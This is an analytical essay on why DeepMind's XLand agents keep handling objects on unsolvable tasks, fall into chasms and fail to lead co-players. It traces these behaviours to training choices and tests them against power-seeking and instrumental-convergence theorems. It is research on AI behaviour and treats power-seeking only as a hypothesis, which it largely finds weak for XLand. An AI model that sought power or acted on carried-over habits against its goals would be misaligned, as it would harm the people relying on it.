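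### Why reward has no influence on these tasks

Stooke and colleagues prove a simple result about goals that pay the same in every state. They define a goal's exploration difficulty as

$$\kappa(g) = \frac{\#\{\phi(s) : r_g(s) = 0\}}{N_\phi}$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the list of true and false values that all the predicates take in state $s$, and $N_\phi$ is the number of different lists that can occur. So $\kappa$ is the share of these combinations that earn nothing. Their Proposition 3.1 states that if $\kappa(g)$ is 0 or 1, every policy is optimal. The proof takes one line. If the reward is the same number $z$ in every state, every policy collects $z$ at every step, so they all get the same total and none can do better.

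This was the team's test for trivial goals. The goal "the co-player holds the yellow sphere" passes it with $\kappa = 1/2$, because it is true in half of the combinations. The formula does not take into account that the co-player will stand still for two minutes.

The argument carries over to a single task, though. Let $S_x$ be the set of states that at least one policy can reach in task $x$, given its world and its co-players. Then

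$$r_g(s) = 0 \ \text{ for all } s \in S_x \quad\Rightarrow\quad V_\pi(x) = 0 \ \text{ for every policy } \pi.$$

When a task cannot be solved, standing still, throwing cubes and walking in circles are all optimal. *SUN* (2026), a paper on agents that choose their own goals, proves a similar result for goals of reaching a particular state. The value of pursuing such a goal is the average of $\gamma^{\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the number of steps taken to reach the state, so the value is zero if no policy ever reaches it.

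The agent also learns nothing from reward on these tasks. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) describes this problem for recent algorithms that make several attempts at each task and reinforce the actions taken in the above-average ones. If eight attempts all score zero, none is above average, so there is nothing to reinforce. XLand's agents would not have trained on such tasks at all, because XLand's filter admits a task only if the agent can beat a random policy on it.

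The agent's behavior on an unsolvable task must therefore come from what it learned on other tasks. The same network weights handle every task, solvable or not. These episodes would then show carried-over habits more clearly than the climb or the cube puzzle, where some of what the agent did worked.

Stooke and colleagues did not publish a comparison of how often the agent holds objects in solvable and unsolvable tasks, but the data for one probably exist. The team's analysis of the network's activations used 3,000 episodes. If unsolvable tasks came up in proportion, about 150 of those episodes offered no reward, which gives some 9,000 moments already labelled for whether the agent was holding an object. Comparing these with moments from solvable tasks, before the agent had reached its goal, would show whether it holds objects more, less or equally often when the task cannot be solved.

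### Falling into a chasm

In the gap tasks, the agent must build a ramp across a chasm to get near an object. Instead, it falls in and can't get out. Stooke and colleagues take this to mean that their agents assume they can't get trapped.

The agent may walk off the edge without assuming anything about chasms. No world in training had a pit without an exit, so a fall only delayed the agent until it walked back up. A policy trained there had no reason to be careful near edges, and it would walk off this one with or without such an assumption. Either way, the fall is a good example of behaviour from training that does harm in a new setting.

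The fall also turns a solvable task into an unsolvable one. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* has a useful quantity for this:

$$\Psi(s) = \sup_\pi P_\pi(\text{success} \mid s)$$

The best chance of success that any policy has from state $s$ is above zero at the start of a gap task, assuming that a ramp is possible. At the bottom of the chasm it is zero and stays zero. An agent that fell in after ten seconds would have 825 of its 900 steps left and could gain nothing from them. Stooke and colleagues do not report whether the agent jumped about, threw whatever was within reach or stood still after falling in, and they do not give the number of episodes.

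This description of the fall may fit one gap task or both, because the tick next to the smaller gap in the team's list is doubtful. If the tick is right, the agent crossed that gap at least once, and the description fits only the bigger one. If the tick belongs to the climb, the agent failed at both gaps.

### Failing to lead a follower

Make Follow Easy closely resembles the impossible floor tasks but can be solved. The agent gets reward when the co-player touches a floor of a certain colour, and the co-player's policy is to stay near the agent, so the agent only has to walk onto that floor and wait.

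The agent is listed as earning no reward on one probe task. Stooke and colleagues attribute this to a lack of theory of mind, the ability to work out what another player wants. The agent can't see the co-player's goal, so they think it needed to experiment to learn how the co-player behaves, which it didn't do.

But the agent could also have succeeded without understanding anything. If it had wandered all over the world, the co-player would probably have followed it across the right floor at some point, and a single step there would have earned a tick. The cross suggests that the agent did not wander much, or at least not there. This counts against a broad reading of the "fallback" idea, in which a stuck agent tries all sorts of things until something works. The team saw trial and error with objects in the cube puzzle, but the follower task needed the agent to try different positions, and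 it seems to have done little of that.

The team then trained the agent on this one task for another 100 million steps, which took about 30 minutes. Each final-generation agent had already trained for 200 billion steps, 2,000 times as many. After the extra training, the agent consistently led the co-player to the floor. The network had already been capable of this behaviour, but its earlier training had not produced it.

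The extra training used reward, which can't teach an agent anything until the agent gets some. The agent must therefore have led the co-player onto the floor by accident at least a few times early on. So the cross probably means that reward was too rare to show up in the episodes the team ran, not that the agent's policy could never have produced it.

The agent's earlier training seems to have made such accidents more likely. On the probe tasks the team chose for this experiment, a network trained from scratch got no reward within 100 million steps in most cases, while the pretrained agent improved on all of them. No amount of this training would help with a task that is truly impossible.

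### Is it reasonable to keep trying?

It makes sense for an agent to keep shuffling cubes for two minutes even when no arrangement can earn reward. The agent doesn't know that the task is impossible, and it can't see its reward, so it gets no signal that its efforts are failing. Its actions also carry no penalty, and it can't end the episode early to do something more useful.

Suppose that an agent thinks there is a probability $p$ that its task is solvable. If it is, the agent expects to collect a total reward $R$ by carrying on. There are $n$ steps left, and each step of trying costs $c$. Doing nothing earns zero and costs nothing. Trying is worthwhile as long as

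$$pR > cn, \quad \text{or} \quad c < \frac{pR}{n}.$$

With a 5% chance that the task is solvable, an expected reward of 100 and 600 steps left, the break-even cost is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 100}{600} \approx 0.008$$

per step. That is less than a hundredth of what one successful step pays. XLand's cost is zero, so the agent should keep trying at any probability above zero, however small.

Discounting lowers the break-even penalty but doesn't change the conclusion. If the reward of 100 came in the last 100 of the 600 steps, XLand's discount factor of 0.99 would reduce the break-even penalty to about 0.0002, which is still above zero.

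The longer an agent fails, the less likely it should think the task is solvable. Suppose it starts out thinking the task is as likely to be solvable as not, and has an 80% chance of solving a solvable task in any 30 seconds. After 30 seconds without success, the probability that the task is solvable falls to 17%, and after a minute to about 4%. If each step carried a penalty, there would usually come a point at which the agent should give up, but without a penalty there is no such point.

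Trying has one downside in XLand. The agent might already have met its goal without knowing it, and moving objects could undo that. Using the same numbers, let $q$ be the probability that the present layout already earns reward. Leaving the layout alone is worth $600q$, while breaking it up to try something else is worth $0.05 \times 100 = 5$. The agent should stop once $q$ is above 0.8%.

This may help explain why the agent stopped moving the cubes in the three-cube episode although its value estimate stayed low. If further shuffling was unlikely enough to help, the agent's faint suspicion that it had already succeeded would have been reason enough to stop. The agent does not have even this reason to stop on an unsolvable task where the goal is visibly unmet, for example because a co-player is holding nothing.

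This shows only that persisting on an impossible task would not be a malfunction, not that the agent weighs up probabilities. If anyone did observe such persistence, that alone would therefore be little evidence of its cause. The calculation also doesn't show how the agent should go about trying.

### What makes other agents stop?

XLand is not unusual in giving its agents no way to quit. *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026) describes a system that searches an unfamiliar place for a named object. An attempt ends only when the system accepts something as its target or runs out of steps. Accepting the wrong object and running out of steps both count as failures. The system cannot declare that the object is missing, so if it is, the search continues until one of those failures occurs.

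According to *Towards General Computer Control with Hierarchical Agents and Multi-Level Action Spaces* (2025), most systems that combine short skills to do long tasks still rely on a timeout or a failure in the environment to end an attempt. The paper's agent, which operates a computer, has an explicit stop action and learns to use it when the screen confirms success. *CaRT* (2025) trains language models to stop gathering information, based on how often the model would succeed if it answered at each step. Both agents learn to recognise that they have done enough, which is a different skill from recognising that nothing will work.

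Most agents that do avoid impossible goals estimate whether they can reach them. *SUN* scores each possible goal by combining its novelty with the learned value of trying to reach it. An unreachable goal has a value of zero, so its score is zero and the agent never picks it. With novelty alone, the agent would favour unreachable goals, because a state it can never reach always looks new. The agent is guaranteed to avoid a goal only if no policy has any chance of reaching it and the learned value is accurate, which it may not be. A goal with a tiny chance of being reached gets a low score rather than zero.

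*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that plan by imagining states to aim for. The model that proposes these states sometimes proposes impossible ones, which the agent then tries to reach. The team added an evaluator network that learns from the agent's experience whether a proposed target is feasible. Part of its training data comes from relabelling old attempts with different targets, which gives it many more pairings of behaviour and target than the agent tried. Agents with the evaluator pursued impossible targets much less often and performed better.

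*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops the same evaluator and separates targets that are never feasible from those that are infeasible only for now. It also tests targets that consist of several neighbouring states, which matters for environments like XLand, where a goal covers a huge number of states and some may be reachable when others are not.

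*MAGELLAN* (2025) uses a different signal, the agent's prediction of how much it would improve at each goal by practising it. The agent, built on a language model, practises in a small text world called Little-Zoo, where about 80% of the goals are impossible, for instance because the plant or water they call for is missing. It spends its time on goals where it expects progress, and impossible goals offer none. The network's internal representations of impossible goals also group by what is missing, so the agent can apply what it learned about one to others like it.

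These methods mostly choose which goal or target to pursue, whereas an XLand agent is given its goal and can't refuse it. Stopping partway through a task matters more when continuing uses up resources. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents recognise infeasible tasks and stop, because every extra step uses computation.

XLand's agents have something like *SUN*'s value estimate in their goal attention module, which in principle lets an agent give up on an option that looks hopeless. But the agent can only switch to another option of the same goal. When the goal has only one option, such as the co-player holding the yellow sphere, a low estimate leads to no particular action.

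## Did the training process produce these behaviours?

Reward cannot shape what an XLand agent does on an unsolvable task, so its behaviour there must come from the rest of its training. The throwing and shuffling could be an artifact of any of three features of DeepMind's method: an unusual reward in the first two generations, a selective kind of imitation between generations, and a filter that kept some tasks out of training.

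### A reward for changing things

Ordinary reward gives an XLand agent a reason to leave things alone, since any object it moves might turn a true goal false without its knowing. Stooke and colleagues give this as the reason why agents trained only on ordinary reward explore too little. For the first two generations they used self reward-play instead, which pays the size of the change in reward from one step to the next:

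$$r^{\text{srp}}_t = |r_t - r_{t-1}|$$

In this example, the goal is false before step 1. The agent meets it at step 3, keeps it true at step 4 and breaks it at step 5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Self reward-play | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under self reward-play, keeping the goal true at step 4 earns nothing, and breaking it at step 5 earns as much as meeting it did. Over a whole episode, an agent that meets its goal at step 100 and then stands still collects 801 points of ordinary reward but only 1 point under self reward-play. If it instead switches the goal between false and true every ten steps until the end, it collects 401 points of ordinary reward and 81 under self reward-play.

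The team also set the discount to zero at every flip, so that nothing after the next flip counts towards the agent's return. If the next flip is $k$ steps away, the agent's return is about $0.99^k$, whatever state the flip leaves the world in. Suppose the agent has to make "the purple sphere is on the white floor" false. Nudging the sphere off the edge and hurling it across the world earn the same return if they take the same time, so training gives the agent no incentive to choose the nudge, even though hurling makes the sphere much harder to bring back.

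The agent is rewarded for changing its goal from false to true or from true to false, so it should keep moving things even when it suspects it has already succeeded. Under ordinary reward, it should stop at that point.

Self reward-play fits fairly well with an agent that shuffles cubes for most of a minute. It fits the climb less well, because throwing a slab about does not change whether the agent is near the pyramid, so the throwing would have earned no reward unless it led to a way up. Self reward-play could have made the agent readier to handle objects in general, but it did not directly reward disorder.

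The end of the cube puzzle is also evidence against a simple version of this explanation. The fifth-generation agent left the cubes in place once they met the goal, whereas an agent still acting on self reward-play would have pulled them apart again. The agent had either lost the habit of undoing its own success or never inherited it from the first two generations.

### Imitation that stops when reward starts

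The imitation between generations could explain why the agent kept one half of the habit and not the other. At the start of every generation except the first, the new agents learned from reward and at the same time learned to copy the best agent of the previous generation, their teacher. An extra training loss measured how far the student's action probabilities were from the teacher's:

$$\ell_t = (1 - r_{t-1})\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi^{\text{teacher}}_t \,\|\, \pi_t\big]$$

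The divergence is multiplied by 1 if the previous step earned no reward and by 0 if it did, so the student copies its teacher only after unrewarded steps. Stooke and colleagues call this exploration distillation, and they used it to help the student find reward without making it a replica of the teacher. They gave the loss a weight of 4 for the first 4 billion steps, then switched it off.

In an episode where the student meets its goal at step 100 and keeps it true, imitation applies to the first 100 steps and none of the other 800. If the student never meets the goal, imitation applies to all 900. So imitation was concentrated on the situations where the fallback behaviour appears.

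This matters most for the third generation, because its teacher came from the second generation and had trained on self reward-play. The teacher had learned to alternate between making the goal true and making it false. The filter in the loss let the first behaviour through and blocked the second. A third-generation agent could thus have inherited a lot of activity while its goal was unmet, without the tendency to undo the goal once it was met. The fourth generation then copied the third, and the fifth copied the fourth.

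One weakness of this account is that, while the goal is false, agents trained on self reward-play and on ordinary reward have nearly the same incentive, which is to make the goal true as soon as possible. The unusual part of self reward-play is what it rewards afterwards, and the filter blocked that part. What got through may have been little more than competent searching. If later agents inherited anything distinctive, it was probably the carelessness that comes from the zero discount, along with some of the teacher's habits when it was stuck. DeepMind's team never showed how a second-generation agent behaves when it is stuck, so we can't compare the final agent with one.

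### The tasks that the filter let through

Dynamic task generation decided which tasks an agent trained on. A program proposed a task, and the agent played it for ten episodes without learning from them. A control policy, which chose its actions at random, also played it for ten. The agent then trained on the task only if it passed three tests, where $R_\pi$ is the agent's return, $R_{\text{cont}}$ is the control policy's, $V_{\text{cont}}$ is the control policy's average and every $m$ is an adjustable threshold:

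1. The agent does not already do well: $\Pr[R_\pi > m_s] < m_{\text{solved}}$.
2. The agent beats the control policy often enough: $\Pr[R_\pi > R_{\text{cont}} + m_>] > m_{>\text{cont}}$.
3. The control policy does badly: $V_{\text{cont}} < m_{\text{cont}}$.

Each agent had its own thresholds, which changed during training. The team used population-based training, periodically comparing the agents in a population and copying a better agent's weights and settings over a worse one's, with small random changes to the settings. The thresholds could never go below zero.

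That last detail is enough to prove that an agent never trains on a task where it always scores zero. Since $R_\pi = 0$, the event in the second test becomes

$$0 > R_{\text{cont}} + m_>$$

Neither term on the right can be negative, so this never happens and its probability is 0. The test requires that probability to be greater than $m_{>\text{cont}}$, which is at least 0, so every unsolvable task fails, whatever the thresholds are. Some solvable tasks fail too, because an agent that rarely scores may not do so in the ten episodes of the test.

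The tests can also wrongly admit tasks that depend on luck. Suppose the agent's goal is for the co-player to hold the yellow sphere, and the co-player picks it up in one episode out of twenty regardless of what the agent does. If a single win by the control policy is enough to fail the third test, and a single win by the agent is enough to pass the second, the control policy wins none of its ten episodes with probability 0.6 and the agent wins at least one of its ten with probability 0.4, so the task enters training about 24% of the time. With ten episodes, the comparison with a control policy makes it likely that the agent's actions affect its return, but doesn't guarantee it, although Stooke and colleagues write that it does.

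The agents almost never trained on a task where giving up would have been sensible. But removing the filter that kept unsolvable tasks out would not have taught them to stop, because every policy is optimal on an unsolvable task. To learn to stop, they would also have needed a penalty for acting.

The filter may still have encouraged persistence indirectly. Every task it admitted was one where the agent had recently beaten random play at least once, so an agent that kept trying had some chance of reward. DeepMind's team also found that the number of predicates that had to change from their starting values before the agent could earn reward rose gradually over the generations. Tasks that reward an agent for doing nothing were rare, if there were any, because the first test removes tasks the agent finds easy and the third removes most of those where the goal is true from the start.

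The third test also bears on the idea that the agent had learned to increase the entropy of its surroundings. It removes any task on which random actions earn a good score, which makes it harder to see how training could have rewarded disorder for its own sake. This is not decisive, because the control policy picks a new random action at every step and so probably carries few objects anywhere. Picking objects up and throwing them takes a sustained series of actions, and might score well on tasks where random actions do not.

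### Worlds where everything was within reach

The worlds were also biased towards making goals achievable. The generator took the largest connected stretch of floor as the playable area and placed objects only there. Worlds of the kind used in testing, which the training worlds resembled, held twelve objects, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes, so they contained every object a goal could mention. The generator could also adapt a world to a game so that every object, player and floor the game named was present and exposed.

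Before training any of the five generations, DeepMind's team filtered many of these worlds. They trained a separate agent on one fixed goal, being near a particular yellow object, and evolved the worlds alongside it. A new world joined the training set only if the agent scored in at least one of 100 episodes and in fewer than half of them, which excluded any world where the yellow object was out of reach.

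An agent trained in such worlds had never looked for something that wasn't there. Every upper floor had a ramp, so continuing to look for one had always been the right policy. This lends some support to the DeepMind team's guess that, in the climb, the agent was looking for a ramp hidden under the objects. The agents' falls into the chasm have a similar origin in their training.

The argument that the worlds and the filter shaped these behaviours is stronger than the one about self reward-play. Both were in place in every generation, so there is no need to explain how their influence survived. But they mainly explain what the agents lack, such as caution near edges or any readiness to stop. They are much less useful for explaining why a stuck agent throws a slab instead of walking in circles.

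### What the ablations measured

DeepMind's team ran ablations, in which they removed parts of the method and trained agents again. In one set, they trained agents from scratch with a varied pool of co-players, as in the early generations. The full method reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. When the team removed the task filter, the zero discount at each flip and self reward-play in turn, each removal led to what they describe as a significant reduction. With none of the three, the agent learned nothing useful.

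A second set resembled the third generation. The agents imitated a teacher trained on self reward-play for the first 4 billion steps, then continued on ordinary reward up to 20 billion. Here the measure was the normalised score at the 10th percentile:

| Change to the method | Effect on the 10th-percentile score |
|---|---|
| Eight agents with fixed settings instead of population-based training | About 20% lower |
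| A simpler network as well | About another 30% lower |
| No task filter, everything else unchanged | About 65% lower |

So the filter mattered most of the parts the team tested in this setup. In a third experiment, the team kept training the fourth generation alongside the fifth. The fifth did better after the same amount of training, which suggests that starting afresh and imitating a teacher brings some benefit of its own.

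These results measure only scores. They show that self reward-play helped agents find reward at all, and an agent that finds reward on more tasks has presumably handled more objects along the way. They don't show whether agents trained without self reward-play throw things less when stuck. A weaker agent gets stuck more often, so removing self reward-play could increase total throwing even while reducing it per stuck moment. Counting the throws would settle this, but the team published no counts.

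The explanation that students inherited these behaviours from their teacher depends on imitation, which no experiment tested. None of the ablations removed only imitation, or let the students copy their teacher at every step.

### Could the habits have lasted to the fifth generation?

The filmed agent belongs to the fifth generation. Self reward-play ended with the second, and the third, fourth and fifth generations trained on ordinary reward. Each of these three began with 4 billion steps of imitation, or about 2% of the 200 billion steps that DeepMind reports for agents of the final generation. If each had kept 80% of an inherited habit, about half of it would be left at the end, and if each had kept 50%, an eighth would be left.

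How much of the habit each generation kept depends on how strongly ordinary reward discouraged it, and there is reason to think the discouragement was weak. In the cube puzzle, about 300 steps separated the first rearrangement from success, and at XLand's discount factor a reward that far away counts for about 5% of an immediate one. Ordinary reward therefore has much less influence on actions early in a long unrewarded stretch than on those just before success. Actions also carry no penalty of their own, so a useless habit in those stretches does no harm unless it delays the reward.

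On the other hand, training on ordinary reward did change a lot. Stooke and colleagues report that third-generation agents quickly overtook their teacher's scores. Undirected activity may also have faded. Playing the hider in hide and seek, the fourth-generation agent moved somewhat randomly, with abrupt changes of direction, while the fifth-generation agent moved deliberately away from the seeker, often up a ramp and round to the far side of a platform. This change would be expected if the agents had inherited random activity that was fading, but also if they were simply getting better at hiding, and it doesn't involve objects.

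If a habit did survive three generations of training on ordinary reward, the most likely reason is that it helped the agents earn reward. Self reward-play could plausibly have introduced the habit, but on the present evidence it is a poor explanation of why the habit lasted. An agent trained on ordinary reward from the beginning might have picked up the same habit later, if it had managed to learn at all.

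### Later work on unsolvable training levels

Since XLand, researchers have studied how to choose training tasks under the name unsupervised environment design. A program called the teacher picks or builds levels, and an agent called the student trains on them. (In XLand, a teacher was instead an agent to copy.) *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes how a badly chosen objective gives the teacher an incentive to make unsolvable levels. The obvious case is a teacher that is rewarded whenever the student fails.

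The usual remedy is to choose levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the student's own. On an unsolvable level both returns are zero, so the regret is zero and the teacher gains nothing by choosing it. But nobody knows the best possible return on a complicated level, so methods have to estimate it, and the estimates go wrong. *No Regrets* (2024) found that the student could already solve most of the levels that one popular method had stored for training, with an average success rate of 85%.

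*No Regrets* proposes learnability as an alternative. If the student solves a level with probability $p$, its learnability is

$$p(1-p)$$

This is 0 for a level the student never solves or always solves, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when $p$ is one half. The levels chosen this way had a success rate of about 50%. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) points out that the formula is the variance of a result that is either 0 or 1, so using it selects levels where the outcome is still uncertain. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also adopted it to choose levels.

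Learnability treats an unsolvable level just as XLand's second test does, and so does a rule in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method estimates regret partly from the student's own predictions of its future reward. When those predictions are too optimistic, the student can appear to have a lot left to learn from an unsolvable level. Because it is usually not possible to tell whether a complicated level is solvable, the method gives a score of zero to any level the student has never solved. This also excludes some levels that are solvable but hard, as XLand's filter did.

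These methods all steer training away from unsolvable levels, so agents trained with them get little experience of such levels, as XLand's agents did. A more useful comparison would be with agents that trained on many unsolvable tasks, and *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) comes close to providing one. Its agents move around a small grid world and follow instructions such as going to a ball and then to a red square. The team drew instructions and levels separately, so most pairs were impossible. For example, an instruction might require the agent to open a red door in a level that has no doors. Agents trained on these random pairs solved almost no problems, while agents trained with regret-based curricula, which favour solvable pairs, did far better.

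This agrees with the 65% drop in XLand when the team removed the filter. Both probably happened because agents learn nothing from tasks that always return zero, and those tasks use up training time. This result is weaker evidence about the effect of impossibility itself, because random pairs also include many that are possible but much too hard. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also measured performance in solve rates, so an agent that wandered about until time ran out would have got the same score as one that stood still from the first step. Their reward was 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, so their agents had no more to gain from giving up than XLand's did.

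### What should happen if each feature is removed

If the training process produced these behaviours, changing it should change them in specific ways. Except in the second row, each prediction below is for a final agent trained with one feature altered.

| Change | What the explanation predicts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward in all five generations | The agent moves objects less while its goal is unmet, especially objects the goal does not mention |
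| Imitation at every step, rewarded or not | Early in the third generation, agents also break up arrangements that meet their goal, until ordinary reward trains this out |
| Unsolvable tasks allowed into training | Lower scores, but no learned tendency to stop |
| Unsolvable tasks allowed in, and a small penalty for acting | Agents stop on tasks they can recognise as hopeless |
| Worlds with missing ramps and inescapable pits | Agents build ramps sooner, and keep away from edges |

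The main test of self reward-play, in the first row, is to train an agent without it, though the first generation may then learn too little for later ones to build on. If the agent still shuffled and threw objects as much, self reward-play would not be the cause, and a more likely explanation would be that the habit is useful.

Another check would need no new training, because DeepMind kept the best agent of each generation to serve as a co-player for later ones. The team could put all five in the cube puzzle and in the room without a ramp, run a few hundred episodes each and count how often they move objects before they succeed. If the activity comes from self reward-play, it should be highest in the second generation and fall from the third onwards. If it comes from ordinary reward, it should hold steady or rise.

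## Are the behaviours useful for most goals?

If ordinary reward kept the agents moving objects, generation after generation, the simplest explanation is that moving objects helped them earn more reward. For goals such as getting a purple sphere onto a white floor or two cubes side by side, an agent that picks objects up has a better chance than one that walks around them.

The general idea is called instrumental convergence. An action is instrumental to a goal if it helps achieve it, and convergently instrumental if it helps achieve many different goals, as earning money does. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) cite the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the hypothesis that highly intelligent agents tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. They also point out that staying alive in an Atari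 game helps both an agent whose goal is to finish the game and one whose only goal is to see new things.

Bostrom's 2012 statement of the instrumental convergence thesis covers means that help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Handling objects might help under most XLand goals but only in worlds like the training worlds, where everything was within reach, and so not in a wide range of situations.

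### A habit that paid, or a means the agent works out

An agent might throw a slab because it has worked out that it needs a ramp. It might also throw the slab because training strengthened whatever earlier agents did before they got reward, and they were often holding objects in their beams at the time. Throwing would be instrumental in both cases, but only in the first would the agent be predicting how the slab will help.

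Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, note that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network pursues reward in unfamiliar situations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which is about much more capable future systems, distinguishes the claim that many goals give an agent a reason to seek power from the claim that training would reinforce such goals. XLand's case may be simpler than either, since training could have reinforced the grabbing itself without any goal motivating it.

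The two accounts differ most in unfamiliar worlds. An agent that works out how to reach its goal should notice when a new world requires different behaviour, while an agent acting from habit will keep doing the same things as long as the world looks enough like training.

### How many goals involve objects?

Stooke and colleagues list all 212 predicates, so readers can count how many give an agent a reason to handle something.

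| What the predicate relates | Number | Does moving objects help? |
|---|---|---|
| Objects with each other, or objects with floors | 126 | Yes, and usually nothing else does |
| The agent holding an object | 9 | The agent has to grab it |
| The agent near an object, or one in view of the other | 27 | Sometimes, but walking is usually enough |
| The co-player and an object | 36 | Often, except for the 9 about the co-player holding something |
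| Only players and floors | 14 | Rarely |

The first row contains 36 pairs of objects that can be near each other, the same 36 pairs with a clear line between them, and 54 combinations of nine objects with six floors. In total, 198 predicates mention a movable object, and the 135 in the first two rows more or less require the agent to move one. An option made of three different predicates drawn at random would include at least one from the first row about 93% of the time. This figure is rough because the real generator also adjusts its games for competitiveness and balance.

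There is a little evidence that handling objects helped. The final agent's biggest gains over the older agents in the test set came on several kinds of task, including those with goals about two objects. Its gains were smaller on goals about the players themselves. But these results measure skill with objects when the goal calls for it, and an agent can have that skill without tending to throw things when it is stuck.

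Throwing is also much less useful than carrying. Suppose a thrown cube is equally likely to land anywhere in a room 20 metres by 20, and the agent earns reward if the cube's centre lands within 1.5 metres of another cube's. The target area is about 7 of the room's 400 square metres, so each throw succeeds a little under 2% of the time, and at least one of twenty throws succeeds about 30% of the time. That is better than standing still, but an agent that can carry a cube would do far better by carrying it. The count therefore supports a habit of picking things up more than it supports the throwing in the film.

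### The same habit under other goals

The count also leaves out negation, and including it would change the result considerably. For example, a room might contain a black, a purple and a yellow cube, with only the black and purple cubes starting near each other.

| Goal | True at the start? | What earns the most reward |
|---|---|---|
| near(black, purple) | Yes | Leave the cubes alone |
| near(black, yellow) | No | Move a cube |
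| near(purple, yellow) | No | Move a cube |
| not near(black, purple) | No | Move a cube |
| not near(black, yellow) | Yes | Leave the cubes alone |
| not near(purple, yellow) | Yes | Leave the cubes alone |

Three goals favour moving something and three favour leaving things alone. The even split is no accident, because in any state exactly one of a goal and its negation is true:

$$r_g(s) + r_{\neg g}(s) = 1$$

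A policy that ignores its goal behaves the same way under $g$ and under $\neg g$, and so do the co-players, who can't see the agent's goal. Its rewards under the two goals therefore add up to 900 over an episode, whatever it does. If a set of goals contains every goal and its negation equally often, every goal-blind policy averages exactly 450 rewarded steps, whether it throws cubes for the whole two minutes or stands still.

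A behaviour that ignores the goal can't be useful across a set of goals that includes the negation of each one. XLand's goals don't quite form such a set, because the negation of a goal with three options of three predicates can need 27 options, which is more than XLand allows. So if a behaviour is useful across XLand's tasks, either the tasks include some goals more often than their negations, or the behaviour depends on the goal.

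Both seem to be true of XLand. The training filter removed most tasks where the goal is true from the start, which leaves mainly the "move a cube" rows. The fallback also depends on the goal in one respect, because the agent stops when it recognises success. An agent that did this perfectly would get all six rows right. Much of the fallback's value therefore depends on how well the agent can tell whether it has succeeded.

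The habit would do harm under some sets of goals. If the filter were reversed, so that every task started with its goal already true and the objects in a fragile arrangement, moving anything could only lose reward. An agent trained on such tasks would probably learn to keep away from objects. An XLand agent that fell back on the habit would do badly there whenever it failed to recognise that the starting layout already met its goal.

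One of XLand's probe tasks, Stay Where You Spawn, rewards the player for staying in its initial position. The agent has a tick for this task, but the tick isn't evidence of restraint. It requires only one rewarded step, which the agent gets at the start even if it moves away a second later.

### What the theorems on power-seeking say

Several mathematical results make instrumental convergence precise, and it is tempting to apply them to XLand. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

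$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest discounted total reward that any policy could collect from state $s$. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state because the agent cannot change the state it is already in, and the factor in front rescales the result to the size of a single reward.

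For example, give every state a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end gets that state's reward forever, which averages 1/2. An agent that can either stay put or move to one other state for good will pick the better of the two, which averages 2/3. So the second agent's position has more power.

The theorem concerns environments where one action leads to a region that contains a copy of everything the other action leads to, and more. Most reward functions then make the larger region the better choice. Here "most" means that if you shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger region as favour the smaller.

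This version assumes that the agent sees the full state of a finite environment and acts optimally. XLand's agents see only what is in front of them and do not act optimally. On the probe tasks the team picked for extra training, the agent scored 39% of the 900-step maximum at first and 77% after half an hour of training.

Turner and Tadepalli don't assume that the agent is optimal. In their example, a game of Pac-Man can end in three ways: a ghost kills him, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. For every set of preferences that ranks the ghost first, there are two others under which he survives, made by swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's or the apple's. An agent that picks an ending at random shows the same tendency, since it avoids the ghost two times in three. The theorem therefore doesn't require the agent to reason about its choices, which makes it more relevant to a habit.

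It does need the agent to be retargetable. For each goal under which the agent picks from the smaller set of outcomes, there must be several shuffled versions under which it picks from the larger set. These versions must all be different, and all must be goals the agent could be given.

XLand fails this condition when the choice is between moving objects and leaving them alone. In the cube table, one of the three plain goals is a "leave" goal, and different colour swaps turn it into each of the two "move" goals, as the theorem requires. But two of the three negated goals are "leave" goals and only one is a "move" goal, which is too few to match them. Shuffling rewards can't turn a negated goal into a plain one, because shuffling preserves the number of rewarded states, and far more arrangements keep two cubes apart than bring them together.

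There is a more basic reason to doubt that shuffling cubes counts as seeking power. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' power differs by at most the range of possible rewards times $1-\gamma$. With XLand's rewards and discount factor, that is 0.01. A cube takes longer to put back, but if each direction took ten steps, the limit would be roughly 0.1 by the same reasoning. So rearranging a room changes its power only slightly. Building a ramp to a floor that was out of reach is different because it gives the agent somewhere new to go.

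*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that instrumental convergence has some truth to it but may have limited predictive value. It argues that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks an agent's options, so the theory gives no reason to expect one choice over another. The choice between two layouts of three cubes seems a good example. According to the paper, the theory should predict more when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which XLand doesn't offer.

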